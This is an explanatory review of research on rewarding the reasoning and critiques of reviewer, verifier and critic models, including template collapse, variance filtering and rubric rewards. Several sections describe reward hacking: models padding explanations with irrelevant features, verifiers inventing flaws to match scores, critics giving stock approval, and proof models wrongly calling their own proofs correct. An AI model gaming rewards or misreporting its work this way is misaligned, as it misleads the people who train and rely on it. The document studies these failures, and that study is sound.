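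In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues studied agents, which are models that act over several steps and write out some reasoning before each action. Trainers often monitor the entropy of this reasoning to check that it has not become repetitive. A standard identity from information theory shows why this check is incomplete:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the variety of the reasoning across all inputs. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, or input dependence. H(Z | X) is the variety among samples for the same input.

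For example, suppose a model reviews four papers equally often and uses eight different texts equally often. The total variety is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify one of eight texts. If each paper has its own two texts, input dependence accounts for 2 bits and variety within one paper for 1 bit. If a second model uses all eight texts equally often for every paper, input dependence is 0 and variety within one paper is 3 bits. A trainer who monitored only variety within each paper would prefer the second model, even though its reviews don't depend on the paper, a failure called template collapse.

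Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it with a retrieval test. For each piece of reasoning, they calculate how likely the model would be to write it for each input in the batch. The reasoning passes if it is most likely under the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, reasoning unrelated to its input would pass 1.56% of the time. A second measure compares the reasoning's probability under its own input with its average probability across all inputs, and approaches zero under template collapse.

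The test is much like Liang and colleagues' experiment with shuffled reviews, but it needs no human reviews for comparison. It has the same weakness, because text that only paraphrases the input would pass.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on puzzles, navigation, mathematics, web shopping, search and programming, mostly with the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B. Without countermeasures, input dependence fell early in training, before the success rate did, while outputs for the same input stayed varied. The reasoning also got shorter in all eight settings where they measured length, though shorter reasoning alone could mean the agents had become more efficient. Some runs kept a nearly perfect output format while input dependence was low, so a format check would have missed the problem.

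Across training runs, the best measure of input dependence had a moderate rank correlation with success (+0.39), while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Part of the +0.39 may come from the choice of runs, because some used the researchers' own countermeasure, which tended to raise both input dependence and success.

### Training on inputs that separate good attempts from bad

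Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a problem of signal and noise. They sorted inputs by reward variance (how much the rewards differed among attempts at the same input) and measured how much the task reward and the regularization terms each contributed to the updates. The task reward contributed more as the variance grew, while the regularization terms contributed about the same amount throughout. For inputs with almost no variance, the task reward still produced sizeable updates, but they contained little useful information. The last row of the table for eight reviews shows how this can happen under GRPO.

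To test the explanation, they divided the inputs at each step into quarters by reward variance and trained four agents, each on a different quarter. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares.

| Inputs used for training | Success rate | Input dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
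| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Input dependence fell from each quarter to the next, and success was about twice as high in the top two quarters as in the bottom two. Entropy did not follow this order. Because the researchers chose the training inputs, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between runs, but it does not completely isolate the effect of reward variance. Attempts at a puzzle that is far too hard or far too easy earn nearly equal rewards, so the quarters probably differed in difficulty too.

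To counter this, the trainer ranks the inputs at each step by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. If eight inputs have variances of 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, the filter keeps the first four. It needs no extra model, and in one set of experiments it shortened each training step by 26% to 41% because fewer inputs entered the update. The next table gives the highest success rates Qwen2.5-3B reached in training with GRPO and with PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives.

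| Task | PPO | PPO with filter | GRPO | GRPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 21.1% |
| FrozenLake (navigation on slippery ice) | 67.0% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6% | 93.2% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 97.9% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

The filter helped most where the agents had a lot left to learn, but it hurt performance on FrozenLake with GRPO. Wang and colleagues found that it works when some inputs have much higher reward variance than others. When all inputs have similar variance, as in one of their FrozenLake experiments, the filter mostly discards useful data. It also stopped helping when they made the ice so slippery that success depended largely on luck, because high variance no longer indicated a useful input.

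Small differences in these results deserve caution. For unfiltered PPO on Sokoban, the paper reports 12.9% in one comparison and 15.6% in another, with the same model and number of attempts per input. The 16-point gain is much larger than this 2.7-point difference, but many of the other gains are not.

One result also weakens the link between input dependence and success. When Wang and colleagues kept every input but only the best and worst attempts at each, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An agent can therefore get better at a task while its reasoning becomes harder to tell apart from its reasoning about other inputs. Filtering the inputs instead raised both measures, success to 23.6% and input dependence to 1.80.

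The role of the KL penalty is also less clear than the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues treat the penalty as independent of the input because it acts with about the same strength across inputs. But it pulls the model towards the reference model, and if that model's reasoning varies with the input, the penalty should help preserve that variation. When the researchers varied the penalty's strength, the variety within each input changed more than input dependence did. An entropy bonus is a more likely cause of template collapse, since it rewards variety even when it is unrelated to the input.

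### From agents to reviews

*RAGEN-2* measured the reasoning that agents write before they act, not reviews, essays or judgments, and nearly all its models had between half a billion and seven billion parameters. A review is a final product, and the model that wrote it may have done its reasoning elsewhere. Extending template collapse to reviewer models is therefore an inference. Researchers could check it by applying the retrieval test to the reviews of a model such as ReviewRL before and after training it only on ratings.

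The filter might also work less well for reviews than for puzzles. When a Sokoban agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, the difference usually comes from its moves. A reviewer model might write much the same analysis eight times but give the paper a 5 in some reviews and a 7 in others. The rewards would differ a great deal, so the filter would keep the paper, but as on the slippery ice, the variance would be mostly luck and little guide to which analysis was better.

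Even a perfect filter would only choose the papers from which the model learns, without changing what earns a reward.

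## Rewarding the analysis as well as the score

A trainer can add a term for quality to the reward. ReviewRL adds the two parts of its reward, whereas *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies a score for the judge's reasons by a score for its verdict. Depending on the design, the quality term may measure whether the flaws named in a review exist, whether the text meets written criteria, or whether someone can use it to improve the work.

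### Adding and multiplying

Suppose one reward measures the accuracy of the score and another measures the quality of the text, each from 0 to 1. Averaging the two rewards gives 0.5 to a correct score with empty text, and also to good text with a wrong score. Multiplying them gives 0 in both cases.

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the effect of either formula depends on the other rollouts. The table shows four reviews of the wheat paper, with each reward simplified to 0 or 1 and the advantages in brackets.

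| Review | Score reward only | Equal sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, right rating | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.41) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Stock, right rating | 1 (+1.00) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Specific, wrong rating | 0 (−1.00) | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Stock, wrong rating | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.41) | 0 (−0.58) |

When only the score is rewarded, training makes a stock review with the right rating more likely. Adding the analysis reward to the score reward leaves that review's probability unchanged, and multiplying the two makes it less likely. But multiplying also penalizes a specific review with the wrong rating as much as a review that fails on both counts, so the model gets no credit for being specific unless the rating is also right.

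When all the reviews in a group earn the same score reward, and that reward is above 0, the two formulas give identical advantages, because both rank the reviews by quality alone and GRPO rescales rewards within the group. The model can still learn to write better reviews from such a group, which it couldn't do with a score-only reward.

The product and the sum differ most on hard inputs. If every score reward in a group is 0, every product is also 0, however much the texts differ. The sum is still higher for the better text, so the model can keep learning, but this can also make a well-argued review with a badly wrong rating more likely.

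Two rewards with equal weights can have unequal influence. If the ratings in a group earn between 0.14 and 1, while a judge model scores every text between 0.6 and 0.7, then with weights of 0.5 the rating can change the sum by 0.43, but the text can change it by only 0.05, so the advantages will mostly depend on the rating.

### Checking that the flaws exist

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes and grades mathematical proofs. Its grader, called a verifier, lists a proof's flaws and then gives a score. To stop the verifier from inventing flaws that fit the right score, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They trained the system in five steps.

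1. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained a first verifier with the reward R_format × R_score.
3. Experts read this verifier's analyses and scored their quality, again as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. Using those quality scores, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to find problems in an analysis and rate it.
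5. They then trained the verifier with R = R_format × R_score × R_meta, where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis.

Suppose a proof omits a detail in its fifth step and deserves 0.5. One analysis identifies the omission. Another includes the false claim that the second step divides by zero. If both give the proof 0.5, both earn 1 under the first reward. With meta-verification, the invented flaw should reduce the second analysis's reward to 0. An analysis that identifies the real omission but gives the proof 0 loses half its reward, even if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 1.

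With the extra term, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the verifier's scores for the proofs were as accurate as before.

However, the meta-verifier produced the reward and both quality averages. Training a verifier to earn high ratings from it should raise those ratings, whether or not an expert would agree with them. The meta-verifier had also learned from a score-matching reward, so its training didn't check the reasons behind its ratings.

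Some indirect evidence supports the method. For later training rounds, Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and used meta-verification to check the flaws reported in them. They gave each proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. These automatic labels replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

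Meta-verification addresses fabrication, which is a different fault from vagueness. The remark "Several steps need more justification" may be true of a proof that deserves 0.5 and would justify that score, but the proof's author would still have to find the steps. A meta-verifier might reject such a remark because it cannot confirm a flaw without knowing where it is. We can't tell whether this happened from the rise from 0.85 to 0.96, which doesn't separate precise analyses from vague ones.

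The model that writes the proofs has a reward that combines a sum with a product. It must follow each proof with an analysis of its own work, because without such training it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Its reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta).

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_score measures how closely the model's own score matches the verifier's, and R_meta rates the model's analysis of its own proof. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the failure and explains it correctly, and 0 if the model calls the proof perfect. If the researchers had multiplied all the parts of the reward, both responses would have earned 0, and the model would have had no incentive to admit the failure.

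### Comparing the reasons with a reference

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, give the meta-verifier an extra input, an expert-written analysis that locates the errors in each proof. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compares the grader's verdict and reasons with this analysis and gives one of four scores. It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The drawback is that experts had to annotate about 2,000 proofs for training.

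The benchmark shows how often a right verdict comes with poor reasons. When Kong and colleagues counted only the verdict, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs. When they also required the reasons to agree with the expert's, the figure dropped to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections failed the stricter test. Across the 11 models, the rate fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

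To measure the effect of the reward, the researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model once with a reward for the verdict only and once with a reward for both the verdict and the reasons.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

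Rewarding the reasons made the verdicts more accurate, unlike in DeepSeekMath-V2. But the test had only 94 proofs, so if about half were invalid, the 4.8-point gain in rejecting invalid proofs amounts to two or three proofs. The comparison also covers only the verdicts, so it doesn't directly show that the reasons improved. Later adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data had a much larger effect, raising the harmonic mean from 66.4 to 79.1.

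A reference can also replace the meta-verifier if the reasons take a form that a program can compare with it. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether an image matches its description. When a model judges that the image doesn't match, it must identify the error, either in words or by drawing a box around it. For words, a small language model checks whether the explanation means the same as a reference. For boxes, a program divides the area shared by the model's box and the reference box by the total area they cover.

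One advantage of boxes is that a generic answer earns little reward. The visual counterpart of a stock comment is a box around the whole image, which earns only 0.05 if the error takes up 5% of the image. Models trained with boxes reached almost the same verdict accuracy on the main benchmark as those trained with words (66.1% and 66.2% for one model, 67.1% and 67.0% for another). Calculating the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per sample with boxes and 20.2 with words. However, few objections to a scientific paper can be expressed as a box.

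Zhang and colleagues also found a drawback to multiplying the verdict and explanation rewards. An explanation is then rewarded only when the verdict is right. They derive that if the verdict is right with probability p, the average learning signal for explanations is p times what a separate reward would give, and its signal-to-noise ratio is at most p times as high. Their models started on the benchmark with p at roughly 0.65, which limits the ratio to about 65% of its value under a separate reward.

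They therefore split the training into two tasks, one that rewarded the verdict on all images and one that rewarded only the box, on extra copies of the faulty images. Compared with the product, verdict accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.8% for one model and from 67.1% to 68.0% for the other. The models also got better at locating described objects in ordinary photographs, by 1.1 and 1.9 points. These gains are small, and the extra copies may have contributed to them. The derivation also omits the within-group rescaling that GRPO-type algorithms apply, so its exact factor may not hold in practice.

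### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a judge model uses to grade a text, and specific detail can be one of those criteria. ProReviewer, which Fang and colleagues published in June 2026, uses rubric grades from gpt-oss-120b for technical depth and for grounding (tying criticism to concrete content in the paper).

Training first used only rules, which covered valid actions, completeness and the accuracy of the rating. The second phase added the two grades. With the published weights, the reward in that phase comes to

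R = validity + completeness + rating + depth + grounding.

The rating term falls by 0.11 for each point of error. If the grades run from 0 to 1, a rating that is four points off lowers the term by 0.44, which a rise of 0.44 in depth would offset. The text therefore counts for much more than under ReviewRL's original reward, where a large rating error removes nearly all of the rating half.

Unlike earlier reviewers, ProReviewer also reads the paper one section at a time and keeps a log of the paper's claims, open questions and its own notes. The system rejects any strength or weakness in the review that doesn't cite entries in this log. A stock comment can still pass this check, but the model has to find an entry to cite.

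On 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers, ProReviewer averaged 0.57 across four text qualities and rating accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that weighted the reward terms equally averaged 0.52. ReviewRL, which Fang and colleagues rebuilt with the same base model, data and reward functions, averaged 0.49. They credit ProReviewer's lead over ReviewRL mainly to the architecture. Replacing the log with free-form reasoning lowered the average to 0.35 and grounding from 0.64 to 0.26, which supports this explanation.

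ProReviewer's success does not show how much the rubric contributed, because the main ablation compares the full reinforcement learning process with fine-tuning alone. Much of the improvement came from producing usable output more often, as the share of valid reviews rose from 29.2% to 98.7%. Among valid reviews, the average quality score rose by 0.15, but this gain combines the effects of the rule-based and rubric phases.

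The evidence that ProReviewer's reviews are good is stronger than for ReviewRL, because it includes human judgments. Five experienced reviewers compared ProReviewer with each rival on 50 papers without knowing which system wrote each review. They preferred ProReviewer for its depth, its grounding and the usefulness of its suggestions in every pairing, with win rates from 51% to 95%. In a separate check of 120 review points, the cited log entries supported 98.3% of the points, and 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. The errors included numbers taken from the wrong row or column of a table.

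Fang and colleagues also tested the systems on 115 conference papers from a dataset by Dycke and Gurevych (2026), who had made three versions of each paper, each with a different logical error inserted. ProReviewer's reviews mentioned 27% of these errors, compared with 17% for the rebuilt ReviewRL and 21% for the best system without special training. A judge model decided whether a review had found the error, but it sometimes accepted a generic request to discuss generalizability as evidence that the reviewer had noticed a particular claim the experiments did not support. A rubric that rewards specific criticism needs a judge that can distinguish it from generic requests like this.

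### A rubric for search queries

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a rubric's contribution on a different kind of text. They trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. A search system that the training did not change then used those queries to look for passages containing the answer.

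One reward depended mostly on the search results. It was higher when more passages with the answer appeared near the top, and it fell if the query dropped important words or was badly formed. The other rewards mixed this with a rubric grade for the query. The rubric came from expert comments on about 100 rewritten queries, and a judge model applied it by giving 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion:

R_rubric = 0.35 × intent + 0.25 × entities + 0.25 × specificity + 0.15 × form,

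with each grade divided by 2. Intent means that the query still asks for the same information, and entities means that it keeps the names, dates and terms on which the answer depends.

Bansal and colleagues trained each version twice, once with rewards based on the top three passages and once with rewards based on the top ten. The table shows how often the top three passages contained the answer.

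| Reward | Trained on top 3 | Trained on top 10 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.91% | 71.91% | – |
| Search results only | 71.94% | 68.98% | 2.96 |
| 15% rubric | 74.00% | 73.58% | 0.42 |
| 30% rubric | 73.62% | 73.56% | 0.06 |
| 45% rubric | 73.92% | 73.63% | 0.29 |

The model trained only on search results lost 2.96 points when the cutoff changed from ten passages to three, and ended up worse than no rewriting. A reward based on ten passages gives some credit for an answer in eighth place, which doesn't help someone who reads only three. The rubric is applied to the query itself, so its criteria hold at any cutoff. When the cutoff changed from three passages to ten, all four trained models lost between 0.8 and 1.1 points.

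The test has about 9,000 questions, so a loss of 2.96 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But each number comes from a single training run, and a second run might give a different result.

The experiment also separates two benefits of a richer reward: it gives the model more groups of queries to learn from, and it changes which qualities are rewarded. Under a binary reward, only 6.5% of groups of eight queries contained queries with different rewards. In 18.3% of groups all eight queries failed, which implies that in about three quarters all eight succeeded. The reward based on search results raised the share of groups with differing rewards to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it only slightly more, to about 44%. Most of the rubric's benefit must therefore have come from what it rewarded, not from having more groups to learn from.

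The result for search queries is relevant to reviews, even though queries are short and aren't analyses. A reviewer model trained only to match ICLR ratings might learn patterns that fit ICLR's scale and fail elsewhere, while a criterion such as grounding applies to papers from any conference.

### When every rollout meets the criterion

A fixed rubric can lose its effect as the model improves. In an example from *RARE* (2026), which trains models on open-ended writing, all eight scripts for a request received full credit because each included the required elements. Since they received equal credit, none had an advantage. The method then replaced the criterion with one about causal coherence. One script kept full credit because its final revelation explained the earlier clues, while two others got partial credit for incomplete explanations.

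The replacement criteria worked best when they targeted flaws. In a comparison on identical scripts, these criteria produced 19.4% more score variance. For reviews, the equivalent would be to replace "names at least one weakness", which a stock review passes, with a criterion that penalizes weaknesses that fit any paper. This gives the trainer a new way to rank rollouts that all score alike, whereas filtering by reward variance drops the inputs that produced them.

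### Rules that a program can check

Judge models can disagree, and their grades can change with the prompt. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, from August 2026, therefore avoids them in the reward. It also leaves out the rating, because the available scores date from after the authors had replied to their reviewers and may no longer match the original criticism. The reward is a sum of four terms:

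- **Format:** up to 1 for the required sections, plus 0.5 if the review has between 2,000 and 10,000 characters or minus 0.5 if it doesn't.
- **Search:** 1 for a moderate number of searches for related papers, −1 for none and −0.6 for too many.
- **Citations:** credit for references that match the text, with a penalty of 1 if any reference is missing from the log of papers the model actually retrieved.
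- **Similarity:** up to 2 for resemblance to a human review of the same paper, according to a learned scoring model called POLAR-7B.

The first two terms reached their maximum within about 100 training steps. After that, they were nearly equal for all rollouts, so they had little influence on the advantages, though they still penalized any review that broke the rules. The citation format also improved quickly. The model took much longer to learn not to invent references, and similarity to human reviews was still improving late in training.

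A program can check that a cited paper exists and that the model retrieved it, but not that the citation supports the criticism. A review could have all five sections, a suitable length and two genuine references, and still offer only stock advice. Of the four terms, only similarity rewards the model for writing anything other than stock advice, and it still relies on a learned model.

After training, similarity improved on POLAR-7B, as expected, and also rose from 0.79 to 0.90 on a second model that was not used in the reward. The evidence from people is weaker. People preferred the trained model's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 90% for GPT-5.2. All the published win rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per model, in which case the gain from training would be a single comparison.

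### Testing a critique by the revision

A trainer can also reward a critique according to whether it helps a second model improve the work. This is still an outcome reward, since nobody grades the critique itself. But the outcome now depends on the critique's content, because the second model has to act on it, much as the LinkedIn summaries had to support another model's prediction.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to programming with a four-step method called CTRL.

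1. A programming model writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic model reads it and writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict on whether the solution is correct.
3. The programming model, which the training does not change, revises its solution using the critique.
4. A program runs the revised solution on test cases. The critique earns 1 if the solution passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.

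The critic writes several critiques of the same solution, and GRPO compares their rewards. A generic critique such as "Consider the edge cases" would suit almost any program, but it gives the programming model little to work with. If another critique in the group identifies the faulty line and leads to a working program, that critique gets a positive advantage and the generic one gets a negative advantage.

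Before reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on critiques that a model had written with access to test results. The table shows results on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. The last two columns show the shares of all solutions that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Critique | Solutions that pass | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
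|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| By the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| Same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

After fine-tuning, the critic fixed more faulty programs but also broke more working ones. Reinforcement learning led to more fixes and fewer breakages. This is good evidence that the critiques became more useful, but only indirect evidence that they became more specific, because the tests measure the programs rather than the critiques.

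The signal is also noisy, because a good critique earns 0 if the programming model fails to carry it out, and a poor one earns 1 if the model finds the error unaided. Xie and colleagues found that this noise made training with PPO unstable, and chose GRPO partly to reduce it.

### Stock approval and needless criticism

Rewarding revisions also has a weakness. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained a model to critique solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, using three versions of the reward. The first was 1 if the revised answer was right. The second subtracted 1 from this if the original answer was right, so fixing an error earned 1 and introducing one earned −1. The third gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revised answer was wrong.

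Under the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative and encouraged the solver to keep its answer. When the answer is already right, a critique that approves it earns the full reward, and the same approval would fit every other right answer. The two rewards had similar effects because they differ only by a constant for critiques of the same answer, so the gap in reward between any two of those critiques is the same under both.

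The third reward made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but also led the solver to abandon right ones, which could reduce the critic's reward by at most 0.2. In all three cases, the critic got better at recognizing either right or wrong answers and worse at recognizing the other kind.

Xi and colleagues therefore brought back the reward for the verdict. In the first stage, the critic received a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it received a reward for successful revisions plus a weighted reward for the verdict, with a KL penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. For a seven-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others. Rewarding the verdict trains the critic to judge whether there is a flaw to look for, and rewarding successful revisions trains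 it to explain the flaw usefully.

*ProCrit* (2026) uses a similar sum for a critic that checks whether another model has correctly detected sarcasm in a post with an image. Feedback that produces no visible improvement earns 0, a rule meant to prevent "generic or unnecessary feedback patterns". The 0 discourages such feedback only if other feedback on the same draft leads to a correction, which puts the generic comment below the group's average. Otherwise, only format and score accuracy can separate the rollouts.

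### Revisions without a test

Unlike programming and mathematics problems, revising an essay has no answer that a computer can check. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards, all based on a judge model, for tasks of this kind.

| Reward | What the judge sees | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critique quality | The request, the first draft and the critique | A specific, important and accurate critique |
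| Outcome gain | The request and both drafts | A second draft better than the first |
| Joint score | The request, both drafts and the critique | A real weakness that the revision addresses |

The first reward can favour a critique that sounds useful but doesn't help. The second can favour a stock critique if the writing model would have improved its draft anyway. The joint score avoids both problems in principle, because the judge has to find the link between the criticism and the change. However, the judge also has more to assess, so it can make more mistakes.

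For a scientific paper, even a revision may be impossible to obtain during training. Revising the wheat paper, for example, would require repeating its experiments with whole districts held out. *ActReview* draws on authors' replies to their reviewers, because these replies often show how to address a criticism. GPT-5.4 used each comment and its reply to state the flaw and suggest what to revise, where and how. People checked 500 of the results and found 84.8% acceptable. The reviewer model never sees the replies, so it has to learn to make such suggestions from the paper alone.

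*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not use revisions because public data on how students revise their work is scarce. Its reward uses scoring models to measure whether feedback addresses the most serious problem, refers to the particular story and gives concrete instructions. Stock feedback lacks these qualities, but the reward again depends on how a model grades the text, and there is no revision to test whether the feedback helped.

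## How quality rewards are gamed

A model games a quality term when it earns more reward without writing better text. Researchers can rarely measure how much of a gain in reward comes from gaming, because the judge model or rubric that sets the reward is often also their best measure of quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using a task where a program can calculate exactly which reasons for a decision are relevant. They trained a model on flawed versions of the exact reward and tracked the true quality of its reasons.

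### Reasons that a program can check

The task is to explain why a security filter allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. Ten features describe each case, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. The filter applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. The model reads the case, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

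There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can run the filter on all of them and find which features determined a decision. Suppose a rule blocks any email that sends passwords to a public web address. The tool, the passwords and the address then guarantee the block, whatever the other seven features are. If none of the three can be left out, they form a minimal sufficient reason. A decision can have several such reasons.

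A program finds the features that an explanation cites. Precision is the share of them that belong to any minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the largest share of a single such reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. In the email example, an explanation that cites only the three relevant features earns 1. One that cites all ten has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.3, so it earns 0.46.

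The researchers built seven flawed versions of this reward:

- Decision only: full reward for stating the right decision, whatever the reasons.
- Sufficiency: a higher reward the more firmly the cited features together guarantee the decision.
- Recall only: the exact reward without precision.
- Noise: random errors in the list of cited features, at a rate of 5%, 15% or 30% per feature.
- Coarse categories: no distinction between related features.
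- Outdated rules: reasons calculated from a rule list with one rule missing.
- Judge model: a small Claude model, instead of the program, identifies the cited features.

### Ten features where three would do

Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations and then trained it for 150 steps with each reward, sampling eight explanations per case. The table gives the exact score on 96 cases from rule lists not seen in training. Every run started at 0.731. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two runs.

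| Reward used in training | Final exact score | Steps without a learning signal | Features cited, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Judge model | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
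| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 → 4.5 |

With the decision-only reward, nearly every explanation earned 1, so in 137 of 150 steps all eight rewards were equal and the model learned nothing. Its final score was 0.017 below its starting score, within the margin of error. The reasons did not improve, but they did not clearly get worse either. The judge's reasons did get worse in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, but that judge had to work out its verdict, while this model could copy the decision from the prompt. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about tasks in which the right score is hard to find.

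The sufficiency reward made the reasons worse. The two runs ended 0.064 and 0.092 below the start, roughly two and three times the standard error. A model can earn the full reward by citing every feature, because citing another feature can strengthen the guarantee but never weaken it. One explanation from the last step attributed a block to eight features, five of them irrelevant. It scored 1.00 under the sufficiency reward and 0.55 under the exact one.

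Listing nearly everything about a case is padding, which is added material that raises the reward without improving the analysis. It also makes an explanation more generic, because such a list would fit whichever rule had caused the block. The padded explanations were nevertheless shorter than before, falling from 65 to 57 words in one run and from 68 to 58 in the other, so a limit on length would not have prevented the padding.

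A reviewer model could do the same if it were rewarded for recall, the share of human criticisms it recovers. It could mention the neighbouring fields in the wheat paper and then add every stock complaint. In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues compared measures of agreement with human critiques on 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. Recall was the most accurate, at 94%, but they chose an F1 score for training, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking.

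### Testing a reward's rankings before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward before training, on texts of known quality. For 60 cases, they generated explanations that cited exactly the right features, half of the right features, all ten features, only irrelevant features, or no features. They also generated some that stated the wrong decision. They then compared pairs of explanations whose exact rewards differed. Selection error is the chance that the flawed reward is higher for the worse explanation, counting a tie as half. It is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a coin toss.

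The decision-only reward had a selection error of 0.504, no better than a coin toss. The sufficiency reward doesn't penalize padding, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order, an error of 0.208. The error was only 0.030 for one set of coarse categories and between 0.023 and 0.042 for outdated rules, depending on which rule was missing.

These tests were more informative than the average reward. With outdated rules, the rewards late in training averaged only about 0.5, although the explanations were good. The low average did no harm, since GRPO-type training uses only differences within a group. The judge model's rewards were too high, averaging 0.884 at the start, when the exact score was 0.731. The researchers informally expected the trained model to exploit this, but the judge's selection error on the training cases was only 0.090, and the trained model reached 0.865, about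 as high as with the exact reward.

That judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the rest. Rating the depth of a peer review takes far more judgment, so the result doesn't show that judge models are safe rewards in general.

The damage, measured as the shortfall from the average score with the exact reward, depends on whether a reward overrates or underrates explanations as well as on its selection error. Per unit of selection error, and after adjusting for steps without a learning signal, rewards that on average overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underrated them (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues explain that an overrating reward can teach the model a bad habit such as padding, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples. They fitted this relationship after the runs had finished, so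 it describes those runs rather than predicting them.

A trainer could run a similar test on a reward for reviews. For the wheat paper, the test texts might be the review about neighbouring fields, the same review with ten stock complaints added, the stock review alone, and a careful review of another paper. If the padded version scores higher than the original, training will probably produce padding. No program can calculate the correct ranking, so the trainer would have to construct texts whose order of quality is beyond dispute.

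### How far the experiment generalizes

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the comparison of sufficiency and exact rewards ten times with different software, using Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency run ended below the exact-reward run every time, and in seven cases by more than two standard errors. But the shortfall was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested several technical differences, such as numerical precision and the number of trained parameters, but none explained the gap. Such a shortfall can also mean that the model improved less, not that its reasons got worse.

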